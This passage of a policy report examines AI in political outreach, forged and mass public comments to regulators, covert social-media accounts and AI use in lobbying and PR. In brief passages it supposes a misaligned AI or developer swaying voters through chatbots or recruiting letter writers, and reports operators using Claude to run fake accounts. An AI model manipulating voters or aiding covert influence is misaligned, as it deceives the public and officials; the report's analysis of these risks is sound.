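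A better design would wait until people replied, then randomly assign half to a conversation with the AI and half to a short answer and a link to the candidate's website. Researchers would need survey answers from about 400 people in each half to detect a 10-point effect, and from about 2,500 in each half to detect a 4-point effect. Defend Our Courts had enough replies to try this if about half of the people who replied also answered a survey. But if two-thirds of a 4-point effect had faded by the time of the survey, even 10,000 replies would be too few.

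This design would show whether the conversations worked on people willing to have them, but it would miss any effect on the 99 percent of people contacted who ignored the text.

### What people think of campaigns that use AI

In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch studied how people judge a campaign's use of chatbots before any conversation takes place. They surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom in February and March 2026. Each participant named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to talk. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign would use a person or a chatbot, and whether it wanted to inform or persuade.

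People in both countries judged the chatbot version more harshly on five of the six measures. On a seven-point scale, they rated it almost 0.6 points less acceptable and the organisation behind it about half a point less favourably. They were also more inclined to avoid the campaign in future, expected it to do less good, and saw it as a slightly greater threat to their freedom to make up their own minds. Telling people that the campaign wanted to persuade them had a much larger effect on that last measure (0.8 to 0.9 points) than using AI did (0.2 to 0.3 points).

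The sixth measure was people's willingness to take part, and the chatbot made no detectable difference to it in either country. That is good news for vendors, but stated willingness is a poor guide to what people do. The average answer was close to the middle of the scale, yet only about 1 in 100 people replied to the texts in Wisconsin.

Some people may even prefer to discuss politics with a chatbot. In the UK, the more participants usually avoided political conversations, the more favourably they rated talking to a chatbot compared with talking to a person. The American result was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. Andrew Missey, the other co-founder of Convos, says in Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* that some voters have longer and more meaningful conversations when they know they are texting with AI. He calls this evidence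 anecdotal, and he has a commercial interest in the claim because he is selling the product.

Disliking AI outreach doesn't seem to stop people from being persuaded by what an AI writes. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which messages about policies moved readers' views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The messages were labeled as written by AI, labeled as written by a human, or left unlabeled. Nearly 95 percent of participants who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far participants' views moved, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they wanted to share it.

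Earlier research was less consistent. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written. In another, people preferred vaccine messages that seemed to come from human authorities. Both experiments measured people's opinions of the messages, not whether the messages changed their minds. Readers may call a machine's argument unconvincing and still be influenced by it.

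So a campaign could persuade the people who talk to its AI but lose the goodwill of those who don't. In Wisconsin, about 1.09 million people got the text and did not reply. If it put one in a thousand of them off voting for Taylor, she lost about 1,090 votes, more than the AI won for her in the high case. If it instead reminded one in a thousand to vote for her, her gain roughly doubled. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. The damage may be smaller when an outside group sends the text, because voters often can't tell who sent it. A woman in Cleveland who gets up to five political texts a day complained to Javaid about this.

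### Where a campaign's AI must identify itself

According to Javaid, campaigns in North Dakota and California must tell people in the first message if they are dealing with a virtual assistant. New Jersey may soon require campaigns to disclose when they use generative AI to give voters information about an election. CBS News reports that most states have no such rule. Deseret News counts 29 states that ban political deepfakes (AI-generated images, video or voices) or require campaigns to disclose them. These laws don't cover what a chatbot writes about a candidate. Deseret News also reports that there is no federal rule on AI transparency.

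Elsewhere, disclosure depends on the campaign. Convos encourages its clients to mention the AI in the first text. The Wisconsin message used the term "virtual assistant", which most people would understand to mean an AI. CBS News tried a Convos demonstration built around Trump's 2024 campaign, in which the AI introduced itself as "an Agent" from the team. That could easily mean a person. In a separate demonstration, CBS News asked the AI whether it was a campaign worker, and it answered that it was a digital assistant.

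If the labelling experiment's result holds, these rules will do little to protect people from persuasion. They may still affect how campaigns behave, because a campaign that has to disclose its use of AI also has to face voters' reaction to it. Santalucia told Javaid that some clients don't want to talk publicly about using the technology, partly because it is unclear how the public will react.

### When voters start the conversation

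General-purpose chatbots largely avoid the problem of reaching voters, because voters come to them. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. ChatGPT told him it shouldn't try to manipulate his views or tell him how to vote, but it compared the candidates on the issues he chose. Other voters told NPR that they use chatbots for minor races that get little news coverage. Voters have the least other information about these races.

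About half of American adults use chatbots, according to the Pew Research Center. If 1 percent of the people who voted in Wisconsin had asked a chatbot about the court race, that would have been 15,000 conversations, more than Defend Our Courts got by sending 1.1 million texts. These people would have chosen when to ask, wanted an answer and probably trusted the chatbot more than a stranger's text. A developer that wanted to influence an election, or a misaligned AI that many people already used, would therefore start with a large advantage over any campaign.

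OpenAI says it monitors its models for bias to keep ChatGPT politically neutral. But Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that outsiders find it hard to know which biases affect the answers, because companies don't disclose how they train their models or choose sources. Batista also thinks a chatbot may select information that reinforces how a voter already leans, which would make voters more confident without changing many votes.

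Chatbots can mislead voters through mistakes as well as bias. Matt Lusty, a political consultant in Utah, told Deseret News that in 2024 he asked ChatGPT which candidate a "MAGA Republican" should vote for. It recommended one because Trump had endorsed him, but Trump had not. A chatbot could repeat that mistake to everyone in the state who asked, and so mislead many more people than a single canvasser could.

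## Automated public support: comments, letters and covert accounts

Between elections, officials learn what the public wants partly from letters and comments, and many US agencies have to invite comments before they adopt a rule. AI could make it much cheaper for a company that opposes a rule to send an agency large numbers of comments, through either grassroots lobbying or astroturfing. The best-known recent case involves water heaters.

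### The South Coast e-mails

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In 2025 its board considered two rules meant to move households from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. The rules would not have banned gas heaters, though news reports often call them a phase-out. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* describes targets for electric heat pumps to make up 30 percent of manufacturers' heater sales by 2027 and 90 percent by 2036. Manufacturers would also have paid $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

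Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran a campaign against pollution rules considered by Southern California's air board. He hired CiviClick, a Washington company that calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026), CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company contacted more than half a million people from its own database and the campaign sent the agency over 20,000 messages. The agency normally gets a handful of comments on an item.

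About 250 people joined the board's meeting on 6 June 2025, in person or online, and spoke on both sides. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5 and sent them back to a committee.

The number of e-mails and some of their contents had made the agency's staff suspicious. One e-mail thanked Wayne Nastri, the agency's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several came from a single CiviClick address but carried different people's names. Staff asked 172 of the supposed senders whether they had written or authorised the messages. Of the five who replied, two said they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it.

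### What the agency's check can show

The agency called its check inconclusive. Three of the five replies were denials, but five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 messages were unauthorised. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. They probably weren't random, because someone who learns that a stranger sent a letter in her name has more reason to reply than someone who remembers sending it herself. If all 167 people who didn't reply had agreed to their letters, the share would be 3 in 172, which would mean about 350 unauthorised messages in the whole campaign. If the five who replied were typical, there would be about 12,000.

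Clevinger suggested that the three people might have forgotten. After the Los Angeles Times published its investigation, he told the paper that AI had not written the letters in this campaign, although CiviClick offers a tool that writes letters with AI and other clients use it. He would not explain how the company had generated the comments or chosen whom to contact, because of confidentiality agreements. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura he was highly sceptical of the denial.

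It is well established that CiviClick delivered more than 20,000 messages and that at least three people disowned theirs, but there is no published proof that AI wrote any of the messages. Many later accounts leave out this distinction. In June 2026, months after the denial, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1159* (2026), quoted a group of local government associations that stated as fact that a consultant had used AI tools to generate the e-mails.

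It is also unclear who paid for the campaign. Klink is a partner at California Strategies, a large lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra. Sempra owns the Southern California Gas Company, which opposed the rules. That gives Sempra a motive but does not show that it funded the campaign. Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about this.

The company's figures are at least possible without mass forgery. They imply one message for every 25 people contacted, which is higher than the reply rate of about 1 in 100 for the AI texts in the Wisconsin court election. But CiviClick was contacting people already in a database of "advocates", who should be easier to recruit, and some may have sent more than one message.

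### Did the messages change the vote?

Two months after the vote, Klink said in a sponsored article in a trade magazine that the platform had made "the ultimate difference". But the article was advertising, and both Klink and CiviClick had a reason to exaggerate. When reporters later asked him about disowned letters, Klink described the campaign more modestly as an important part of a larger effort.

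Unnamed people inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the e-mails almost certainly influenced the decision. These sources know the board much better than outsiders do, but they didn't cast the votes. The agency's spokeswoman would not say whether the campaign had mattered.

The board had other reasons to vote no. The gas company and its allies had spent months encouraging mayors to oppose the rules, and Klink said almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups were on his side. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of the newspaper's original article, reports that the Trump administration's US attorney for the area had threatened to sue if the board penalised gas appliances. Many speakers at the meeting worried about cost, and so did Janet Nguyen, a board member who voted no.

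Two of the seven opponents would have had to vote the other way for the rules to pass, assuming a tie meant defeat. The flood of e-mails quite possibly moved two politicians who were already nervous about costs, but all seven might also have voted no without it. Nobody randomly assigned the e-mails to some board members and not others, so we can't tell from the vote which is true.

### The Bay Area and North Carolina

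A similar dispute followed around San Francisco, where board members of the Bay Area Air District received e-mails asking for studies of the economic impact of the district's rules. The Common Sense Coalition, organised by a business group called the Bay Area Council, ran the campaign through the Speak4 platform. The San Francisco Chronicle found that at least 10 of the 85 e-mails obtained by a watchdog group had been sent in people's names without their consent, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents’ Identities* (2026), a reprinted Sierra Club press release. This evidence of unauthorised messages is much stronger than the South Coast evidence. Speak4 advertises AI-written letters, but the organisers deny using AI.

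Both sides in the Bay Area have since claimed to be winning. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that the group declared victory after regulators recommended delaying rules that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. A month later, the Sierra Club credited its own supporters with keeping the rules moving forward (*A Breath of Fresh Air. Bay Area Residents Win Again*, 2026).

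Mass e-mails seem to have hurt the cause they were meant to help in Forsyth County, North Carolina. The pipeline company Williams wanted local support for 24 miles of new gas pipe, and the seven county commissioners received hundreds of nearly identical e-mails in favour, including one from an address beginning "sexdemon". Two commissioners wrote back to constituents, who said they had not sent the e-mails, according to E&E News' *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline*.

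A Williams employee told the commissioners that the senders had opted in because they supported energy infrastructure, according to the Carolina Political Review (2025), which traced the campaign to CiviClick. He would not confirm that each of them had agreed to the specific message. If someone had once ticked a box in favour of "reliable energy", her denial that she wrote to her commissioner and the company's claim that she had signed up could both be true. The employee's explanation may apply to the other cases too.

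| | South Coast | Bay Area | Forsyth County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | CiviClick | Speak4 | CiviClick |
| Known messages | More than 20,000 | 85 | Hundreds |
| Disowned | 3 of the 5 people who replied | At least 10 | Some, according to two commissioners |
| Did AI write them? | Company denies it | Organisers deny it | Not established |
| What happened next | Board rejected the rules, 7 to 5 | Still in dispute | Commissioners became suspicious |

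People have faked public comments by the million without language models. In 2021 the New York attorney general's office reported that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission about its 2017 repeal of net neutrality rules were fake. One college student had submitted 7.7 million of them with a simple program that made up names. Software could already produce comments in huge numbers, so AI mainly adds variety, because it can make every letter look as if a different person wrote it.

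### A test with state legislators

In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether lawmakers' offices would treat AI-written letters as real (*The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation*, 2023). They sent 32,398 e-mails to 7,132 state legislators. The e-mails took positions on six issues, including gun control and health care. People wrote some of them, and GPT-3, then the most advanced publicly known language model, wrote the rest. The researchers chose at random which kind each legislator received and counted the replies.

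Legislators answered about 17 percent of the human-written e-mails and about 15 percent of the AI-written ones, a gap of just under two percentage points. The difference is probably real in a sample this large, but it would hardly matter to anyone sending thousands of e-mails, who would get about 90 replies using AI for every 100 they would get by sending the same number of human-written e-mails.

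A reply shows that an office thought a letter was worth answering, but it doesn't show that the letter changed anyone's mind. Staff answer many letters with a standard paragraph, and may do so without wondering who wrote them. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether offices will answer AI letters than of how much influence those letters have.

GPT-3's writing was crude by today's standards, and a current model would probably close the gap in reply rates. But in 2020 almost no legislative office was looking out for AI-written mail, and many are now. A repeat of the experiment might find that offices answer AI and human letters equally often, but answer both less than they used to. No one appears to have published such a test with a recent model.

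### Why cheap letters should count for less

Officials learn something from a letter partly because it took some effort to write. In Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, said that public engagement relies on this friction. If AI reduces the effort to zero, he asked, "how do I know what really matters to the public anymore?" Economists call this kind of action a *costly signal*, which is informative because people who didn't care wouldn't bother.

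Suppose a member of the committee in the water-heater case wants to know how many households in her district the spare-parts clause would seriously bother. She thinks it could be 1,000 or 100. If one bothered household in ten writes to her, she will get about 100 letters if the number is 1,000 and about 10 if it is 100, so she can easily tell which is true.

Now a consultant pays for a campaign that adds between 1,000 and 3,000 letters, depending on his budget. The member gets between 1,100 and 3,100 letters if the clause bothers many households, and between 1,010 and 3,010 if it bothers few. Since 2,000 letters could arrive in either case, she learns almost nothing about her district from that total, only that somebody was willing to pay for a campaign.

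Offices have dealt with this problem for decades by discounting form letters. Staff can set aside 2,000 identical messages and read the 100 that people wrote themselves. In surveys by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, staff have long said that individual letters influence an undecided member far more than form letters do. If an AI words each of the 2,000 letters differently, staff lose the easiest way to tell them from the letters people wrote themselves.

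People who still write their own letters lose the most, because staff who can't tell those letters from automated ones will discount them too. Plummer made this point to Planning Magazine and added that the checks agencies introduce will also discourage real people from commenting. The consultant loses little, and if he expects letters to be worthless in two years, he has a strong incentive to send as many as possible now.

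An important exception is a letter that makes a sound argument, because the argument is just as sound if a machine wrote it. A British service called Objector uses AI to search planning applications for grounds on which a neighbour could object, rank them by strength and draft the objection. The couple who designed it had spent hundreds of hours opposing an application themselves. An objection that identifies a real breach of planning policy may succeed even if the council knows that AI found it. Such services could help people who can't afford a planning lawyer, but they could also send a small planning office more objections than it can handle.

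### Have officials begun to discount letters?

There are signs that officials have become warier of public comments, but nobody seems to have measured how much. The North Carolina commissioners grew suspicious of the e-mails within weeks, although crude mistakes gave those away. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) cites a June 2026 Bloomberg report that some agencies were considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written. The South Coast agency has considered a secure portal for comments and a requirement that a human verify each one. The Bay Area district may replace e-mail with a website, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026).

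These measures check whether a sender exists, so they hinder a forger but not a consultant who recruits real people. Nader Afzalan, who studies technology and community feedback at Berkeley, suggested to Planning Magazine that agencies also ask for a postcode or something that shows the sender's stake in the matter. A council planning a bike lane could ask people whether they cycle. But an AI that fills in the rest of the form could answer that question too.

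Officials could instead give more weight to forms of support that still take effort. Each of the local governments on Klink's side had to answer to its own voters for its position. Those 250 people gave up part of a day for the board meeting. Phone calls from constituents changed votes in the Michigan experiment, but AI voices are now good enough that a call no longer proves a person is on the line. An official could also rely on organisations she knows to tell her what their members think, which would make an established trade association or a trusted lobbyist more valuable.

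### California's law and what it leaves out

California's bot law predates the South Coast case, but it covers only attempts to mislead people in order to sell them something or influence their vote in an election, so it doesn't apply to comments on a regulation. Twenty-two state and local officials asked the attorney general and four district attorneys in March 2026 to investigate the two California campaigns, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026).

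Senator Cabaldon introduced a new bill, SB 1159, the day after the newspaper's investigation appeared. It passed without a single vote against, and the governor signed it on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sheppard's *California Government Access Law Amendments* (2026). The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), does three main things:

- It makes clear that AI systems are not "persons" or "members of the public" under the state's laws on open meetings, public records and rulemaking. An AI agent therefore has no right to speak at a school board meeting or to get an answer to a records request.
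- It forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency.
- It lets people use AI for their own comments and requests, as long as the volume and frequency are reasonably consistent with what an ordinary person would send.

The ban applies only if the offender used AI. Both Californian campaigns deny using it, and if that is true, the ban would not have covered them even if every letter was forged. CiviClick supports the law and says its platform already complies. Older laws against fraud and impersonation may cover forgeries made without AI. After the net neutrality case, New York's attorney general used such laws to obtain more than $4 million in penalties from three companies that had supplied fake comments.

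The ban will be hard to enforce. The law allows agencies to use detection tools that another California law requires AI developers to provide. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says those tools identify AI-made audio, images and video, so they would be of little use for checking e-mails. The committee also said it was unclear what effect the bill would have, because no agency was treating AI systems as people.

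Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. They asked how an official would decide that a comment came from a machine without questioning the person who sent it, and feared agencies would use suspicion of AI as an excuse to ignore people. California's open meeting law lets people comment under an alias, which is hard to combine with proof of identity.

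The law also doesn't seem to restrict using AI to recruit letter writers. Suppose the heater company's AI talks to 100,000 Californians and persuades 5,000 of them to send one letter each. Every letter comes from a real person who agreed to it, so nobody has made a false representation. The petition experiments suggest that AI would be good at this, at least with people who already agree and are willing to talk to it. A misaligned AI that recruited people this way would not itself need the right to comment.

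### Covert accounts

Politicians and journalists also judge public opinion from social media, where anyone can invent a supporter by opening an account. AI developers publish threat reports about customers they have caught using their models to do this. The reports describe people using AI to write posts in several languages, create believable biographies for fake accounts, and reply to their own posts to make them look popular.

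Few of these operations seem to have reached many people. OpenAI's first report on the subject, in May 2024, covered five operations, including ones from Russia, China and Iran. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation has spread. In 2025, Anthropic described a more professional service that ran over 100 false accounts for several clients. The operators used Anthropic's model, Claude, to write the comments and to decide when each account should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral. The operators seem to have wanted a steady presence instead, which is closer to what a PR firm sells.

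A developer may not be able to stop an influence campaign by having its model refuse to help. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, and that ChatGPT had refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

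These reports probably understate how well covert accounts can do, because developers can describe only the operations they catch. Someone who runs a freely available model on their own computers doesn't appear in them, and the most successful accounts may have gone unnoticed. Still, the reported failures plausibly share a cause. A new account has no followers, so hardly anyone sees its posts, however well AI writes them.

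## AI inside lobbying, consulting and public relations firms

Someone at a firm usually reads the bill, chooses an argument and writes a draft before a letter or campaign text goes out. The letter on behalf of the drug company Alkermes came from an early test of whether AI could do this work. Nay gave the model a summary of each bill and the company's description of its own business. Before drafting any letter, the model had to decide whether the bill could affect the company, explain why and rate its confidence out of 100.

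The model judged whether a bill was relevant to a company in 485 pairs and got 75.1 percent right. Most of the bills were irrelevant, so answering "no" every time would have scored 70.9 percent, only about 20 fewer correct answers. The model was also overconfident, as it was right on only 79 percent of the 433 pairs where it rated its confidence above 90. Accuracy is also a poor measure of what a lobbyist needs, because missing a bill that would cost a client $40 million is much worse than reading an irrelevant one.

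Nay was more interested in the trend. The model's immediate predecessor had scored 52.2 percent, far worse than always answering "no". *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal reasoning tests for language models, later adopted the exercise as its "Corporate Lobbying" task.

### What lobbyists use now

Nay expected much better results from a model with more information about the bill and the company, and newer tools supply that information. The PR trade publication O'Dwyer's describes Willard, a tool for lobbyists that Précis AI began offering more widely in June 2026. Willard draws on millions of federal documents and has several AI models check one another's claims. Gongwer, a statehouse news service, promotes a tool that summarises bills and compares an issue's progress across states. These descriptions come from the sellers, so they are better evidence of what lobbyists want than of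 how well the tools work.

In Bloomberg Government's *Lobbyists Flirt with AI While Remaining Cautious of its Promises*, Cristina Antelo of Ferox Strategies said junior staff used AI to monitor and transcribe congressional hearings, but people still had to read and edit the results. Another lobbyist, Miller, hoped that analysing legislation faster would help his small firm compete with larger ones. He and others said they would resist using AI to write proposed legislative text. AI can produce such text, so their reluctance may have more to do with who would be held responsible for a mistake that became law.

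Models can also help predict how lawmakers will vote. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites a simulation of votes in the European Parliament that scored 0.793 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This may be less useful to lobbyists than it sounds, because party membership alone predicts many votes and lobbyists mainly need to know about the few members who are wavering. Such models also give different answers when the question is reworded, and they lean towards progressive positions unless told whom to imitate.

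The companies with the best access to AI are still hiring human lobbyists. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) reported that AI companies were hiring more outside lobbying firms and expanding their own policy teams. Bloomberg Government put lobbying firms' revenue from AI-related work at nearly $300 million since the start of 2023, with OpenAI and Anthropic among the clients whose spending rose most. Oprysko's *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (2026) reported that this work brought in more than $53 million in the first quarter of 2026, 36 percent more than a year earlier. AI companies should be among the first to know if AI could replace a well-connected lobbyist, so their hiring is some evidence that it can't yet. But they might hire people even if AI were nearly as good, because a lobbyist's fee is tiny compared with what they could lose from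 a bad law.

### How much of the work goes to AI

Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, studied 200,000 conversations between Americans and Microsoft's Bing Copilot in the first nine months of 2024. They matched each conversation to work activities in the O*NET database and gave every occupation a score. An activity counts only if people brought it to Copilot often enough. Its contribution to the score is then

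importance to the job × share of conversations in which the AI completed the task × share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity.

Suppose writing press releases accounts for a fifth of a job's importance. If the AI completes the task in 80 percent of conversations and can handle a moderate part of the activity in half of them, press releases add 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.08, to the job's score.

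Media and communication workers, the group that includes PR specialists, scored 0.38, the highest of any group. PR specialists scored 0.36 and ranked 23rd among individual occupations, according to Ragan's *The AI revolution*. Managers in advertising, marketing, PR and sales scored 0.18, probably because they spend more of their time dealing with staff and clients.

The scores are mainly useful for comparing occupations, because they depend heavily on how often people must bring an activity to Copilot before it counts. A score of 0.36 doesn't mean that AI can do 36 percent of a PR specialist's work. The scores are also of little use for judging lobbyists' work, since lobbyists would make up only about 4 percent of PR specialists even if every registered lobbyist were in that category.

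The data are also old. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) applied the same measure to Microsoft's workplace version of Copilot and found scores of at least 40 percent for the job families that consist mainly of information work. Some of that increase must come from studying people at work instead of the general public.

Newsletters, shareholder reports and similar publications accounted for 21.5 percent of the use of Anthropic's model Claude that matched PR specialists' work, according to a third-party website that republishes Anthropic's usage data. Press releases accounted for 6.7 percent and developing PR strategies for 2.8 percent. People seem to use AI most for documents, whereas the occupational database O*NET rates responding to the media as the most important part of the job.

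### What practitioners report

Political consultants took up AI quickly between 2025 and 2026. *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (AAPC, 2026) reports a survey of 213 members of the American Association of Political Consultants, the industry's trade body. In March 2026, 57 percent of respondents used AI every day, up from 34 percent a year earlier. But only 11 percent described it as a core part of the services they sell, and 13 percent actively used agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

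Asked where AI had helped most, 38 percent of the survey's respondents chose drafting proposals, presentations and internal documents, and 37 percent chose summarising or analysing large amounts of text. No more than 26 percent chose writing e-mails, texts or fundraising appeals. So AI seems to have helped consultants more with running their businesses than with addressing voters.

Some groups report that AI saves them time on fundraising. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* reports that Tech for Campaigns, the Democratic marketing group, claims to have cut the time it spent drafting appeals by a third in 2024. For someone who spends 30 percent of the week drafting, that would free 10 percent of the week.

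Sixty-four percent of Republican consultants use AI daily, compared with 49 percent of Democratic consultants. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) attributes the difference partly to Democrats' worries about privacy and their own jobs. The Democratic National Committee has barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allows Google's Gemini.

In the AAPC survey, more than 60 percent of consultants put deepfakes among their top three concerns about AI in campaigns, while only about one in six chose lost jobs or less need for skilled consultants. But 57 percent of respondents were owners or partners, who might see a smaller payroll as a saving. Miller, the lobbyist who hoped AI would help his small firm, also worried that companies would want smaller lobbying teams.

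The survey results don't cover fees. Clients spent a record amount on federal lobbying in 2025, so cheaper drafting hasn't obviously reduced their total bills. But demand for lobbying on subjects like tariffs grew at the same time, so AI could still have lowered the price of research.

PR staff took up AI earlier, and their use has levelled off. The University of Minnesota's *Attitudes towards AI in public relations and the general public* (2026) summarises a survey of 500 communications professionals run by Muck Rack, which sells software to PR firms. About 75 percent used generative AI, roughly the same as the year before and up from 25 percent in 2023. Of those who used AI, 12 percent used agents. Muck Rack has a commercial interest in making AI use look normal, but it has little reason to invent the levelling off.

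### Choosing the message

Political consultants are paid partly for knowing what will persuade people, but there is good evidence that they are poor at predicting it. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, collected 172 messages campaigners had used on 21 issues and tested them on 23,167 people. They then asked 1,524 practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict which had worked best. Both groups did barely better than chance. Practitioners with more experience or expertise in an issue did no better than other practitioners (Yale University, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, 2024).

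The practitioners did have a more realistic idea of how hard people are to persuade. They may also be better than the public at spotting a terrible message, but this study could hardly test that because practitioners had already chosen to use all 172 messages. Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* reports that 72 percent of the practitioners were Democrats, so the result is less certain for Republicans.

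A campaign can instead test its messages on voters. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 617 advertisements that 51 Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had tested in 2018 and 2020. Common theories, such as that attacks or new facts work best, explained very little of why some advertisements persuaded voters more than others. Features that seemed to help in 2018 did not help in 2020. Several of the researchers worked for Swayable, the company that ran the tests, but they analysed every experiment in its archive, not just the successes.

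In 2020 races below the presidential level, the average advertisement raised support by 1.2 percentage points, and the standard deviation between advertisements was 0.5 points. These figures can be used to estimate what good judgement is worth. Suppose a campaign has made five advertisements and can afford to run one. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the best of the five will on average be 1.16 standard deviations better than a random choice. Someone who predicts the effects imperfectly can expect a gain of

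*r* × 1.16 × 0.5 points,

where *r* is the correlation between the predictions and the true effects. The values of *r* below are invented:

| How the campaign chooses | *r* | Expected effect of the chosen advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 1.20 points |
| By slightly informed instinct | 0.1 | 1.26 points |
| With a fairly good forecast | 0.5 | 1.49 points |
| With a perfect test | 1 | 1.78 points |

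In this example, choosing advertisements by instinct makes the advertising about 5 percent more effective, compared with nearly 50 percent for a perfect test. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues estimate that campaigns should spend over 10 percent of their media budgets on testing. They add that testing helps rich campaigns most, because a better advertisement is worth more to a campaign that can show it to millions of people.

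Language models may offer a cheaper forecast. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, at least as good as human forecasters' predictions. Combining the model's forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone. The economist Steve Bickley, commenting on a later version published in *Nature*, noted that GPT-4 had estimated effects about twice as large as the real ones. A campaign could still use such forecasts if it only wanted to know which message is best.

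However, 0.85 is too high to use in the formula. The 70 experiments covered many subjects, and predicting which of two very different experiments will have a larger effect is easier than ranking five similar advertisements for the same candidate. The correlation was lower in a second set of experiments, each of which compared many treatments.

Simulated voters can also give wrong answers to the questions a local consultant cares about most. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and Hsu, 2026) tested whether models could predict Taiwanese voters' answers to survey questions. The models were right 67 percent of the time on attitudes to parties but only 23 percent on sovereignty, which is central to Taiwan's politics. Models may also be poor at evaluating their own work. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) tested news that AI had rewritten to appeal across party lines, and simulated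 Republicans responded more favorably than real ones did.

This ability to rank messages also creates a problem for AI developers. Bickley describes a test of whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. A model that refuses to write such posts might still help someone choose the most harmful ones from a collection.

Message testing has not put many campaign strategists out of business, presumably because clients also pay them to decide which voters to contact, manage staff and keep nervous candidates from making rash decisions. Clients may also be unable to tell good advice from bad, since a campaign has only one result and many possible explanations for it. In that case, consultants could keep their jobs for some time after AI starts giving better advice than they do.

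### Why PR firms want someone else to tell the story

The heater company could buy an advertisement saying the spare-parts clause would raise prices. Its PR firm would prefer a newspaper to make the claim, because readers know the company would make it whether or not it was true.

Suppose readers think a company's claims are true half the time. An advertisement doesn't change that estimate. But if a reporter publishes 80 percent of the true claims she receives and only 20 percent of the false ones, a claim that appears in her newspaper has an 80 percent chance of being true. Her report is more valuable to the company than an advertisement because she might have refused to write it.

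Research on persuasion has long treated the source of a message as important, but the choice of messenger did not reliably predict success in the 617 campaign advertisements. This may be because viewers know that the campaign chose and paid for everyone in its advertisement, whereas a reporter is more independent of the campaign.

AI could write a separate pitch to each of 500 reporters, mentioning something that reporter had recently published. The first firm to do this might get more coverage, but if every firm does it, reporters will have less time to check each claim. Suppose half the claims pitched to a reporter are true, and she publishes 60 percent of the true ones and 40 percent of the false ones. Readers should then give a claim in her stories only a 60 percent chance of being true, which would make the coverage that PR firms sell less valuable. Reporters might respond by reading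 pitches only from people they know, which would protect established firms.

Muck Rack's survey figures cover PR staff, not the journalists they pitch, so they can't show whether AI-assisted pitches get more or less coverage. They also don't show how well AI handles a crisis. When a reporter asks why the company stopped selling parts for a five-year-old heater, AI could draft several answers within a minute. But somebody still has to find out what happened, decide how much to admit and persuade the chief executive to admit it. A well-written answer that turns out to be false would make the crisis worse.

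### Shaping what chatbots say

Officials now consult AI, which gives PR firms a newer reason to care about it. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reports a survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff in which 27 percent said AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025. That put AI level with experts and web searches. The survey came from Penta Group, a consultancy that advises companies on their reputations and so benefits when clients worry about officials consulting AI.

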